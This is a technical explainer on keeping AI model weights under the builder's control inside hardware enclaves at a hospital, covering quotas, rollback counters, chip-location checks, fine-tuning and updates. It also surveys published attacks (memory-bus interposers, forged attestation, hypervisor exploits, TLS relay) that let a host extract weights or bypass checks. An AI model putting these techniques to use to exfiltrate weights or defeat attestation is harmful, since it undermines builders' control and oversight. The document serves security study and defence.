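Here d measures the complexity of the family of models that the imitator chooses from, and C is a constant. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers in the formula. The proof assumes that the original model belongs to that family, that the inputs are a random sample, and that training finds the best fit. Real training on large networks isn't guaranteed to find the best fit, so a builder can't use the theorem to work out how many answers its own customer would need. The hospital might need far fewer than the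 formula implies, since it bought the model for one task and only has to imitate it on that task.

The builder can cap the number of answers, return a diagnosis without probabilities, or forbid imitation in the contract. A table in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a paper on governing downloadable models, also lists watermarks, fingerprints, registries of where models came from, and legal liability. It includes protecting the weights in a TEE as a hardware defence against "extraction / distillation". A TEE does defend against extraction, where someone steals the weights, but it does nothing to prevent distillation.

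Sealing the model may make distillation harder to detect. When customers send queries to the builder's servers, the builder can look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of systematically varied inputs. In the hospital's container, the builder must not see any queries, to protect patient privacy. A program inside the container could count the queries and enforce a quota, but this only works if the hospital can't start a clone with its own count or restore a copy from before the count went up.

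### Keeping the model on approved machines

Each NVIDIA GPU signs its attestation with its own key, so the builder's policy can list the hospital's own GPUs instead of accepting any Blackwell chip. A sister clinic with identical servers would then get no key from the broker.

A builder can also put the key in the device. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) burned a key into the fuses of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for running AI outside data centres. Fuses are write-once memory, and in this design only the TEE can read the key. The TEE derives a second key from it to decrypt the model. In their tests, which ran small image-recognition models on the CPU alone, an unmodified model took 6% longer per answer this way.

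The device needs no broker or internet connection, which would suit a portable scanner in a rural clinic. But the builder can't withdraw a key that is already in the hardware, and if the device fails, its encrypted copy of the model won't run on a replacement. Vandenberghe and colleagues also assume that nobody interferes while the builder installs the key, and they leave out physical attacks.

Sometimes the host has a good reason to move a running model, just as cloud operators move virtual machines to repair the hardware underneath. An approved move has to transfer the whole state and shut down the original, since otherwise there are two copies. It must also transfer any monotonic counters. If they restarted from zero at the destination, the container could no longer distinguish an old saved state from the latest one. TALOS, a system described in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through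 Verifiable State Management* (2025), extracts the counter values along with the rest of the state and ends the process if the destination doesn't load them correctly.

### Checking which country a chip is in

A list of approved chips does not show where they are. The hospital could move its server across a border, and the attestation would look the same. Governments that restrict chip exports have the same problem on a larger scale.

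A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a chip answers a challenge from a server in Frankfurt within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip has to sign the answer, or a decoy near Frankfurt could reply for it. A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion or a deliberate delay could also cause it. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

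#### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's GPU monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, now includes a check of this kind. NVIDIA first presented the service as an opt-in tool that customers would install themselves to track power use, temperature and errors. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which cites Reuters, reports that the software could also use a GPU's attestation data and the delay in its messages to NVIDIA's servers to estimate which country it was in.

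The tool stopped being optional for some customers on 30 November 2026. NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

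An open-source program on the host machine collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service. NVIDIA says the service checks, daily or on demand, that the chips are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. This attestation works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, while the older Hopper chips get only the monitoring. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration that used timing to locate NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper chip. The commentary was published by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that supports such tracking.

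Fleet Intelligence can raise an alarm, but it doesn't lock anything. The program on the host only reads data, and whoever runs the host could switch it off. NVIDIA would notice that the data had stopped and could ask questions or stop selling to that customer, but the chip would keep computing. A builder who wanted a lock could have the broker require recent proof of location, if NVIDIA or someone else supplied that proof in a form the broker could check. The requirement for neoclouds wouldn't cover a hospital that runs its own servers.

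#### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require some form of checking. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, and that Congress was on course to pass the package within days.

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily make chips report their location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. That version gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, which must make checks for illegal diversion as reliable as practicable. Location signals would qualify, but so would periodic audits at the buyer's site, and the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman,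 a blogger who claims no legal experience, objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because the owner could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. This is a fair criticism of audits, but it applies less to a signed signal that the verifier can request at any time.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for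 comment. Still, the service that NVIDIA now imposes on neoclouds suggests that its recent chips can support at least a rough estimate of location.

### Why a saved state can be run many times

Suppose the hospital's container holds an assistant that has a memory and handles requests for patient records. A dishonest administrator asks it for a celebrity's file, and it refuses. If the administrator saved the container's state beforehand, they can restore that state and try a different wording. They can do this a thousand times, and the assistant will remember none of the earlier attempts.

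Encryption doesn't prevent someone from restoring an old saved state, because the container itself produced that state. The ciphertext is intact and its authentication code is valid, so decryption and authentication both succeed. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring old model weights can also bring back known weaknesses, such as backdoors that the builder has since removed.

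Rewinding matters much less for a model that keeps no memory. Running the diagnostic model on a second scan from the same starting point is normal use. Rewinding is a risk when something has to persist between requests, such as a quota, a licence's expiry date, an audit log or an agent's record of what it has already been asked.

### Christiano's single timeline

In *Secure homes for digital people*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) asks how hypothetical people who exist as software could stop others from duplicating or rewinding them. An attacker could save a snapshot of such a person and try a billion inputs until one produced the desired response. Christiano assumes that a cryptographic method called indistinguishability obfuscation already hides the person's code and prevents tampering. Even so, he argues, no ordinary computer can by itself stop an attacker from running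 many valid histories from the same snapshot, so something outside the computer has to record which history came first.

His solution uses a small tamper-resistant device with a signing key and a counter, k. A program called the controller guards the protected software and keeps its own record of the current step. In the hospital's container, the TEE would protect the controller. Each new input, x, goes through four stages:

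1. The host sends x to the device.
2. The device signs the pair (x, k) and raises k by one.
3. The host gives x and the signature to the controller.
4. The controller checks that the signature covers this input and the step it expects. If so, it processes x and moves on to the next step.

Say the administrator saves the assistant's state at step 41 and then sends request a. The device signs (a, 41), and its counter goes to 42. The administrator then restores the saved state and sends request b. The restored controller requires a signature on (b, 41), but the device can now only sign (b, 42), so the controller rejects the request.

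The administrator still has the signature on (a, 41), so they can replay that request. If the assistant's random choices come from its saved state, the answer will be the same as before. If they come from outside that state, the administrator can repeat the request until they get an answer they like. The clones of Ten gave their operator a choice in the same way.

The old signature also has a legitimate use. If the power fails after the device has signed but before the controller has processed the request, the hospital can restart from the last saved state and submit the same signature again. If the hospital has lost the signature, the container is permanently stuck, because the device will never sign that step again. A host could cause this deliberately, although switching off the machine would have much the same effect.

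The scheme lets the protected person authorise a second copy by accepting another device's public key, preferably one that the device's maker has signed. Each copy then has its own counter and timeline. A remote service could replace the device, but every new input would then require a round trip over the network.

#### A simpler device that reveals one of two secrets

Christiano also describes a version for simpler hardware, which he thinks might be easier to build. Each device stores two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. A trusted manufacturer makes the devices and gives each a serial number, n. The two secrets are the manufacturer's signatures on (n, 0) and (n, 1).

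At every step the controller has a list of 100 unused devices. The host submits an input together with the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the next step. The controller hashes the input and serial numbers into 100 bits, one for each device on its current list. The host must then get each of those devices to sign (n, 0) if its bit is 0, or (n, 1) if its bit is 1. The controller proceeds only when it has all 100 correct signatures.

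If the host restores the old state and submits a different input, the hash changes in at least one bit. At least one device would then have to reveal its second secret, which it will not do. The host can't avoid this by naming different devices for the next step, because the controller also hashes their serial numbers.

Each step uses up 100 devices, so a thousand requests would take 100,000. Even 100 per step may be too few, because someone who could compute the hash would expect to find two inputs with the same 100-bit result after about 2⁵⁰ attempts, which is feasible on current hardware. They could then run both inputs from one snapshot. A practical version would probably need more than 200 devices per step.

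Christiano sketched a third version, in which a small quantum computer holds a secret that nobody outside can copy and irreversibly changes it at each step. He thought this had at least an 85% chance of working but said it needed new ideas and analysis. It would fail against someone with a quantum computer large enough to run the whole protected program.

### The counters that real hardware has

Real TEEs keep the host out of their memory, except in attacks such as DDRop (covered in the next section). The host generally still controls the disk, so its usual chance to rewind the container is at a restart, when the container reads its saved state back in.

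SGX once offered monotonic counters for this purpose. According to earlier measurements that Sommer and colleagues cite, the counters took 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and wore out within days. Briongos and colleagues report that they are not available in the cloud. Confidential virtual machines, which most providers now use, have no such counter, so a party that the host doesn't control has to keep the count elsewhere.

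CVM-Store, which Sommer and colleagues built for AMD's confidential virtual machines, detects rewinding with an outside counter service. The virtual machine stores a counter value with the data it saves. When it reads the data back, it compares the stored value with the service's current value, and an older stored value shows that the data has been rewound. The service must also verify the virtual machine's identity. Otherwise an attacker could feed old state to a modified program or attach a valid counter to the wrong machine. CVM-Store therefore ties both the storage keys and the counter to attestation, which takes about 188 milliseconds.

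Contacting the service after every write would be slow, so CVM-Store can group writes into batches. The operator chooses how often to update the counter, at intervals between 1 and 281 milliseconds in tests. After a crash, the host can rewind the system only as far as the last batch the service recorded. An administrator probing the assistant for patient files would gain little by rewinding it a quarter of a second. For a payment system, even one lost transaction could matter, so the operator could choose to confirm every write.

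The protection slows access to large files only a little. With encryption, tamper detection and rollback protection all on, writing ran within about 1% of the disk's raw speed, and reading was between 1% and 19% slower. Weights are a favourable case because the builder writes them once, so CVM-Store can compute a tree of hashes for them at that point and never has to update it.

*Rollbaccine* (2025) describes a system that copies disk writes to other machines, so that a rewound disk no longer matches its replicas. When a program asks for a write to be permanent, it must wait for the copy to arrive, but the system can copy other writes in the background. Existing applications can use it unmodified. But the hospital owns every machine in its server room and could presumably restart all the replicas together, so at least one would need to be elsewhere.

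The same goes for a counter service. The hospital can't run it alone if its purpose is to restrain the hospital, and if the builder runs it, the hospital needs a working connection to the builder whenever the container saves something important. Periodic renewal, as in the Weight Custody Manifest, gives coarser protection. With a trusted clock, a container restored from last month's state would detect that its authorisation had lapsed, but the host could still rewind it between renewals.

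### What can be changed inside the container

"The model" in everyday speech includes several things that the builder has to protect separately.

The weights are the easiest to protect, because they should never change between versions. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) packs a model into a read-only disk image that the virtual machine mounts when it starts. The image includes hashes of its contents, so altered data fails a hash check. Anyone who packs the same model with the same tools gets an identical image, so an outsider can confirm that the hash belongs to the published weights.

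The TEE's measurement covers the serving code, the program that feeds inputs to the weights and returns the answers. Like the hashes of the weights, the measurement can only reveal changes, so a model that already had a hidden backdoor when it was hashed will still pass the check.

Prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each request, can change its behaviour without changing the weights or the code. For example, an instruction to report only findings above 95% confidence could make a diagnostic model miss early tumours. The hospital can't edit the prompt if the builder includes it in the measured software, but the measurement doesn't cover a prompt that the hospital supplies when the model runs. The hospital may have good reasons to write its own prompts, so the parties would have to agree on which instructions are fixed.

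Memory includes conversation history, notes an agent writes for itself, and any database it consults. Memory changes constantly, so it has no fixed fingerprint to check against. The container can encrypt it and use a counter to detect old versions. But the container cannot verify that an entry is true, so a false note in a patient's record will affect the answer just as a true one would.

Signing the finished model also leaves its history unchecked. In a draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that existing tools for signing model files don't cover the training data or the model's outputs. Sharif proposes a separate check at each stage, from collecting the data to signing individual answers. With a signed answer, the hospital could later show which version of the model read a particular scan.

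### Fine-tuned versions

The hospital might want to adapt the model to its own scanners by training it further on local images, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning produces new weights with a new fingerprint, and the original approval doesn't cover them.

If an approved training program does this work inside the container, the hospital never sees readable weights, but it can still do damage. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20, compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had never released that model's weights, but customers could fine-tune it through an online service. A sealed container with a fine-tuning function would put the hospital in the same position as those customers.

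The builder could forbid fine-tuning, or allow it and test every derived model before approving its fingerprint. Testing raises a privacy problem because the new weights may contain traces of patients' records, so the hospital might not be allowed to send the weights abroad. The builder's tests could instead run inside the container and release only the scores, but the hospital would have to check that the scores couldn't reveal any other information.

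The parties also need a record of which model a new version came from, and the Weight Custody Manifest provides for one. This record can show that the hospital's version descends from an approved model, and so comes under the same licence, but not that the safeguards survived the training.

### Owner control without a TEE

Cheng and colleagues proposed OML in 2024 to give owners this kind of control over models that anyone can download. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". In the full scheme, the user runs the model locally but needs a token from the owner for every input:

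p = σ(h(x), owner's secret key)

Here x is the input, h(x) is a cryptographic stand-in for it, and σ is the procedure that produces the token, p. The packaged model should answer almost as well as the original with a valid token, and clearly worse without one. A hospital could keep its scans private and still pay for each use.

If a separate check in front of the model runs it only when the token is valid, anyone with the file can find the check and delete it. A sealed container uses hardware to prevent such edits. Cheng and colleagues instead want to build the check into the model's calculations so that removing it would be as hard as training the model again. They prove this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but its workings stay hidden, exists for such models.

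OML 1.0, the system Cheng and colleagues built, is more modest. It trains fingerprints into the model so the owner can later recognise an unauthorised copy, and adds financial penalties to discourage cheating. They call this "next-day security" because the owner finds out about misuse only afterwards. That can be enough to collect payment, but it doesn't meet their own definition of loyalty, which requires the system to block forbidden uses before the model answers. They also list robustness under fine-tuning among the open problems, so a user who trains the model further might erase the fingerprints.

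The Weight Custody Manifest, published two years later, relies on hardware again. It does not change the model's calculations, and it has a broker authorise a whole period of use, whereas OML would have the owner authorise each input. A builder can try this on existing servers but must trust the chip maker.

### Who can update the container

Any container will need repairs. Researchers may find a flaw in the serving software, or the hospital may discover that the model misses tumours on images from a new scanner. But whoever can install a repair can also install a harmful change. The builder could send an update that removes a safeguard or copies scans to its own servers, and the builder's government could order it to do so.

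SGX illustrates the choice on a small scale. A developer can seal an enclave's data to the exact program or to the developer's identity. If the data is sealed to the exact program, no other program can read it, including the next version of the same one, so an updated program loses access unless the old version hands the data over first. Data sealed to the developer's identity survives updates, but any program that the developer signs can read it on that machine. If the hospital's records were sealed this way, the hospital would have to trust every program the builder might ever sign.

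Requiring the hospital's approval as well as the builder's would prevent secret changes, but a cautious or understaffed hospital could then leave a dangerous flaw in place for months. The builder could respond by refusing to renew the old version's authorisation, which would force the hospital to choose between an update it hadn't reviewed and no model.

Protection against rewinding makes a bad update harder to undo. If the container refuses every older version, the hospital can't go back to last week's working model when this week's starts missing tumours. Either the builder has to reissue the old software under a new version number, or the container needs a way to authorise a rollback. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes deliberate, secure and auditable rollbacks for confidential cloud applications. The hospital could then return to an earlier version, and the system would record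 that it had done so.

A builder could also make a container that nobody can update. It would be safe from malicious updates and from government orders to change it, but its faults would be permanent. If the model missed tumours on the new scanner's images, the hospital's only option would be to stop using it on those images.

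## How have the hardware locks been broken?

The builder's lock works only if the hospital cannot read the TEE's memory and only a genuine chip running the stated software can produce an attestation for it. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers defeated both protections on current Intel and AMD server processors. Some of their attacks require opening the server, some require only control of its software, and others exploit the connection that carries the attestation evidence. The hospital hosts the server, so it is well placed to attempt any of them.

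### Attacks on the memory modules

A server's memory sits on modules that plug into slots near the processor. A processor with a TEE encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, because anyone who opens the case can reach the wiring between the two. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record the traffic or interfere with it.

#### TEE.fail: ciphertext that repeats

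Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe an attack that became public in October 2025. Its target is the deterministic memory encryption in server TEEs. In simplified form:

ciphertext = E(memory key; address, data)

The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognise a value that has appeared before and build a dictionary of the ciphertexts for known values.

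Signing software is a good target for attackers who can observe which parts of memory a program reads. A program that makes a digital signature often computes a small table, then looks up one entry for every few bits of a secret number. Someone who can tell which entries the program fetched can work out the secret number, and from that the signing key. Chuang and colleagues used this method on the Intel program that certifies each machine's attestation keys, and needed to observe only one signature. The machine had all of Intel's updates and the best attestation status, "UpToDate".

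The stolen key let them sign attestations for software running outside any TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that they forged one with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level. A thief who wanted the diagnostic model would use an approved measurement instead. The broker would then send the model's key, and the thief could decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

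Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) adds fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the list.

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's checks without breaking a GPU. They forged evidence for the processor and presented it with an attestation from a GPU in another computer, as if that GPU were their own. This let them run a language-model application with no TEE protection while passing attestation for NVIDIA Confidential Computing. The key-release exchange described earlier has the same weakness, because the GPU's signed evidence doesn't identify the processor beside it. The builder relies on the software in the processor's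 TEE to use the right GPU, and can't rely on that software if the processor's evidence is forged.

On AMD's Zen 5 chips, researchers extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. These chips have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading even the encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop an interposer, which reads the data off the wires.

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an earlier attack by the same group on Intel chips with the older DDR4 memory. According to the Ethereum forum post, the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data private with SGX. The network then sent them the secret seed that its members share. Battering RAM, an attack from another team, also worked on DDR4. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Battering RAM's interposer makes several addresses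 lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker exploit the same deterministic encryption.

These attacks mostly targeted keys, because a key is short and gives access to everything else. But weights can leak through ciphertext too. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights this way.

#### DDRop: memory that is out of date

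*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the fact that memory encryption on current Intel and AMD servers provides no freshness, meaning that the processor can't tell whether data is the latest version. The attack rolls back live memory one write at a time. Its interposer makes a memory module discard a write and hides the failure from the processor. When the processor next reads that address, it gets the old contents, which decrypt normally.

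The parts for each DDRop interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, not counting design and assembly. Someone can install the device in minutes, and the attack then runs entirely in software. Earlier interposers for DDR5, the current type of memory, were easier to notice because they were bulky and had to slow the memory down, whereas DDRop runs at full speed.

On Intel TDX, the researchers discarded the writes that should have blanked out a new table of memory addresses. The table kept old contents that they had prepared, which let their own virtual machine reach any address in the server's memory.

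In one experiment, researchers switched on debug mode in a victim's confidential virtual machine. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. After a successful attempt, the host could read the machine's memory unencrypted and then restore the original settings, and the victim's attestation status never changed. A hospital hosting the model could use this attack to take the unencrypted weights as they passed through the processor's TEE on the way to the GPUs, without attacking the GPUs.

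In the other attack, the researchers started a virtual machine containing a backdoor and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. TDX then signed a valid attestation for the false measurement. Intel's stronger memory mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents the debug attack but not this one. The forgery is especially awkward for the builder because the attacker doesn't steal a signing key, and the signature and chip are both genuine. DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD SEV-SNP, but the researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on TDX.

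### Attacks through the host's software

The hospital's administrators also control the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and the hypervisor. AMD's design treats both as potentially hostile. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two attacks on SEV-SNP that researchers published in November 2026.

Mior, from ETH Zurich, interferes with the server's start-up, when a security processor on AMD's chip fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The researchers redirected some of those writes to a graphics card they controlled. Start-up finished without errors but left part of the real table unfilled, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections, turn on debugging in a confidential virtual machine, and read and change its memory. This worked in all 1,000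 attempts. In a second test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software.

The Mior attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. A server for running AI models is likely to have several graphics cards already. The team tested one chip, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, and thinks the two previous generations may also be affected. Ciphertext hiding was on during the tests and did not prevent the attack.

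Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, requires only control of the hypervisor. The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, but by then the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into its cache, and it does not clear it. The hypervisor can then work out the leftover data from small differences in timing. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, though they had first modified the virtual machine to pause while the key was where the attack could read it. They say a real attacker could instead step through the program until the key appeared there.

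AMD lists fixes for both, dated 12 August 2026. Mior's is a firmware update, and Skyfall's is a microcode update, which changes how a processor carries out its instructions. But customers get the fixes in a BIOS update from their server's manufacturer, and AMD planned to supply manufacturers with the Skyfall fix in November and the Mior fix only in December. Some customers would therefore have read about Mior before they could install the fix.

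Several other attacks on SEV-SNP came out in the same year. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changes a setting that keeps the security processor's view of memory consistent with the main processor's. The two processors then work from different versions of the same data, which lets the hypervisor turn on debug mode and read and write protected memory. The attack needs only hypervisor privileges and succeeded every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips tested. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an April attack on AMD's Infinity Fabric with similar results. StackWarp, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January, can recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature.

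Staleus doesn't apply to Intel's TDX, which lacks the kind of security processor that Staleus targets, but Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists two attacks on TDX from 2024, TDXdown and Heckler.

Exploiting flaws of this kind takes few resources, but they can usually be patched. The hospital has to install the patch, though, and a dishonest hospital would prefer not to. The broker can force it to by requiring a minimum patch level, provided that the machine can't report a false one. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that software from Meta, WhatsApp's owner, checks the patch level in a certificate signed by AMD, which compromised firmware on the server cannot forge.

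### Attacks on the connection

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. Attested TLS adds attestation, so that a client, such as a hospital sending scans to an AI service, can check that a TEE is at the other end. But the attestation evidence can be genuine and still describe a different machine from the one receiving the data. Researchers have found two ways this can happen, which some press coverage treated as one.

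#### Diversion

In a diversion attack, someone redirects a client's connection to an unintended machine. Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, used the example of a bank to explain the problem to an internet standards mailing list in February 2025. Ordinary TLS lets a customer verify that the website belongs to the bank. The proposed protocol replaced that check with attestation, so the customer would learn which software the server was running but not whose server it was.

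An attacker can exploit this with one compromised machine anywhere, as long as the chip maker hasn't revoked that machine's certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports diversion attacks on Intel's own protocol and on a draft internet standard. Sardar proposes requiring the server's usual certificate as well as the attestation, so that an attacker would have to break into that particular server.

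#### Relay

In a relay attack, the attacker passes the client's challenge to a genuine TEE and presents the TEE's answer as its own. *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet), accepted for the ESORICS 2026 security conference, studies this attack using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a technical draft, summarises the results.

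The paper concerns protocols that send the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. It tested seven ways of binding that evidence to the connection:

1. a random number from the client's opening TLS message
2. a separate random number that the client sends for attestation
3. a value derived from the keys early in the handshake
4. the server's public key
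5. the attestation number and the early value
6. the attestation number and the public key
7. the attestation number, the early value and the public key

All seven bindings failed because the server sends its evidence before the handshake produces the key that encrypts the client's data, so the evidence can't refer to that key. The sixth binding was the most widely used, appearing in Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI and the updated specification for Meta's AI service.

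How serious this attack is depends on how easily an attacker can get the server's temporary private key. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* says the attacker must first extract that key, for instance through a side channel or physical access. Sakurai agrees that the better bindings fail only if a private key leaks, but says bindings that contain just a random number are weaker. Sardar and colleagues reply that such a key could also leak without physical access, because software inside the TEE generates it and may do so badly. They point to a flaw that could make some Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while reporting success.

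Their draft compares the severity scores of attacks on confidential computing. The relay flaw scores 7.5 out of 10, against 5.9 for Fabricked and 4.0 for Staleus, and they conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The ranking is less informative than it looks, since TEE.fail and WireTap have no score, probably because the chip makers don't count physical attacks as vulnerabilities in their products.

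The fix is to attest after the handshake, when the final key exists, either as a second attestation or as the only one. Cocos AI changed its binding in version 0.9.0. The draft standard was withdrawn in July 2026, and in September another supplier, Privasys, switched to attesting after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues said that September that Contrast and Meta's service were still vulnerable. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing the application, its certificates or its TLS software.

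Trail of Bits found a simpler fault in Meta's service, whose attestation reports contained no timestamp and no random value from the client. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys and replayed them indefinitely. The challenge in the key-release exchange is meant to prevent this.

#### Does sealing the key to the container avoid the problem?

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that a service can prevent impersonation by checking the TEE first, giving it a secret only if it passes, and basing the later connection on that secret. A machine that can't attest never gets the secret, so it can't impersonate one that did. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software that works this way.

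The builder's broker follows the same order. Its evidence contains a challenge and a temporary public key, much like the sixth binding in the list above, but the broker encrypts the model's key with that public key. As long as the temporary secret key stays inside the TEE, a relay can't decrypt what it forwards. In the TLS attack, by contrast, the client sends the relay data it can read.

Van Lare's remedy can't make up for false evidence, because it assumes sound hardware, as he notes the TLS research did. An impostor with a key stolen through TEE.fail can attest and will receive the secret. Diversion is also possible without forgery if the broker accepts every genuine chip, because an approved program on a sister clinic's server would pass attestation. Securely delivering the model's key does not protect the scans that the hospital later sends to the container. Those need a connection with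 its own binding, for example one based on a secret that the container received after attestation.

### Should a TEE withstand the owner of the machine?

Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying the research did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

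The researchers object that this leaves out the adversary that customers buy the product to guard against. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the server. They list threats from technicians and contractors, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by a government. Chuang and colleagues add that chip makers design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, while many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator.

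The chip makers have some grounds for the exclusion. AMD had already stated it in its technical paper on SEV-SNP, so nobody who read the paper should have been surprised. In a large cloud company, few people can both enter the server hall and reconfigure a particular customer's host, and the company would lose a great deal if one of them were caught. A TEE that stops remote intruders and dishonest administrators is still worth having there.

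What AMD will fix is less clear-cut than its statement suggests. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD began releasing fixes for it in December 2025. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* treats some attacks that a malicious hypervisor can carry out purely in software as out of scope, so a builder can't assume that every out-of-scope attack requires physical access.

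The chip makers' defence doesn't apply if the builder fears the hospital itself, because the operator that Intel and AMD rely on to guard the machine is then the attacker. The hospital owns the building, and the same small IT department may hold both the server-room keys and the administrator passwords. The hospital can take as long as it likes over an attack, and nobody there would report an interposer.

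The TEE protects the hospital's patient records from the builder more reliably than it protects the builder's weights from the hospital, because the builder has no access to the server room. An interposer would pose little risk to the records unless the builder supplied the server and had tampered with it first.

Most hospitals would never try any of this, but a builder with 300 customers sends the same weights to 300 buildings, and a thief needs only one careless or dishonest customer to get them.

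### One stolen key and everyone else's checks

A thief may not need to enter any of those buildings. The key that Chuang and colleagues extracted from one Intel machine can sign attestations for software running anywhere. If the builder's policy accepts any up-to-date Intel chip, the thief could buy a suitable server, extract its attestation key at home, get a copy of the encrypted model and ask the broker for the model's decryption key. The hospital's server would be untouched, and its logs would contain no record of the theft.

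Encrypting each customer's copy under a different key would not limit the damage much, because every copy contains the same weights and an attacker needs to open only one. Secret's blockchain was more directly exposed, since every validating machine held the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network.

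Cloud customers face a variant of this. deeglaze observes in *Move fast, make shit* that the cloud provider decides which machine runs each job. The provider could extract the secrets of one server and then send that server every job the provider wanted to read.

### Defences and their limits

#### Guarding the machine

Installing an interposer requires physical access to the server, so locks, cameras and inspections help. A builder could insist that the server go into a data centre run by someone independent of the hospital, or into a sealed cabinet that a third party inspects. The first option may conflict with the rule that the model has to run on the hospital's own servers. Neither option would stop someone who had tampered with the server before delivery, or a government that ordered the guard to give it access.

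#### Lists of approved machines

Every major TEE has a permanent identifier for each chip. If the builder's policy lists only the hospital's chips, evidence from the thief's server fails the check. Stealing that server's attestation key doesn't help, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to its chip. The thief would have to attack one of the listed machines.

Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a way for an organisation to vouch for many machines at once. In TEE Anchor, the organisation signs a certificate for each chip's identifier. A verifier first checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the identifier in it matches a certificate from an organisation it trusts. This added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. Sakurai compares the design with four earlier ones:

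| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation, according to Sakurai |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, on behalf of registered cloud companies | AMD chips only; apparently not open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel chips only |
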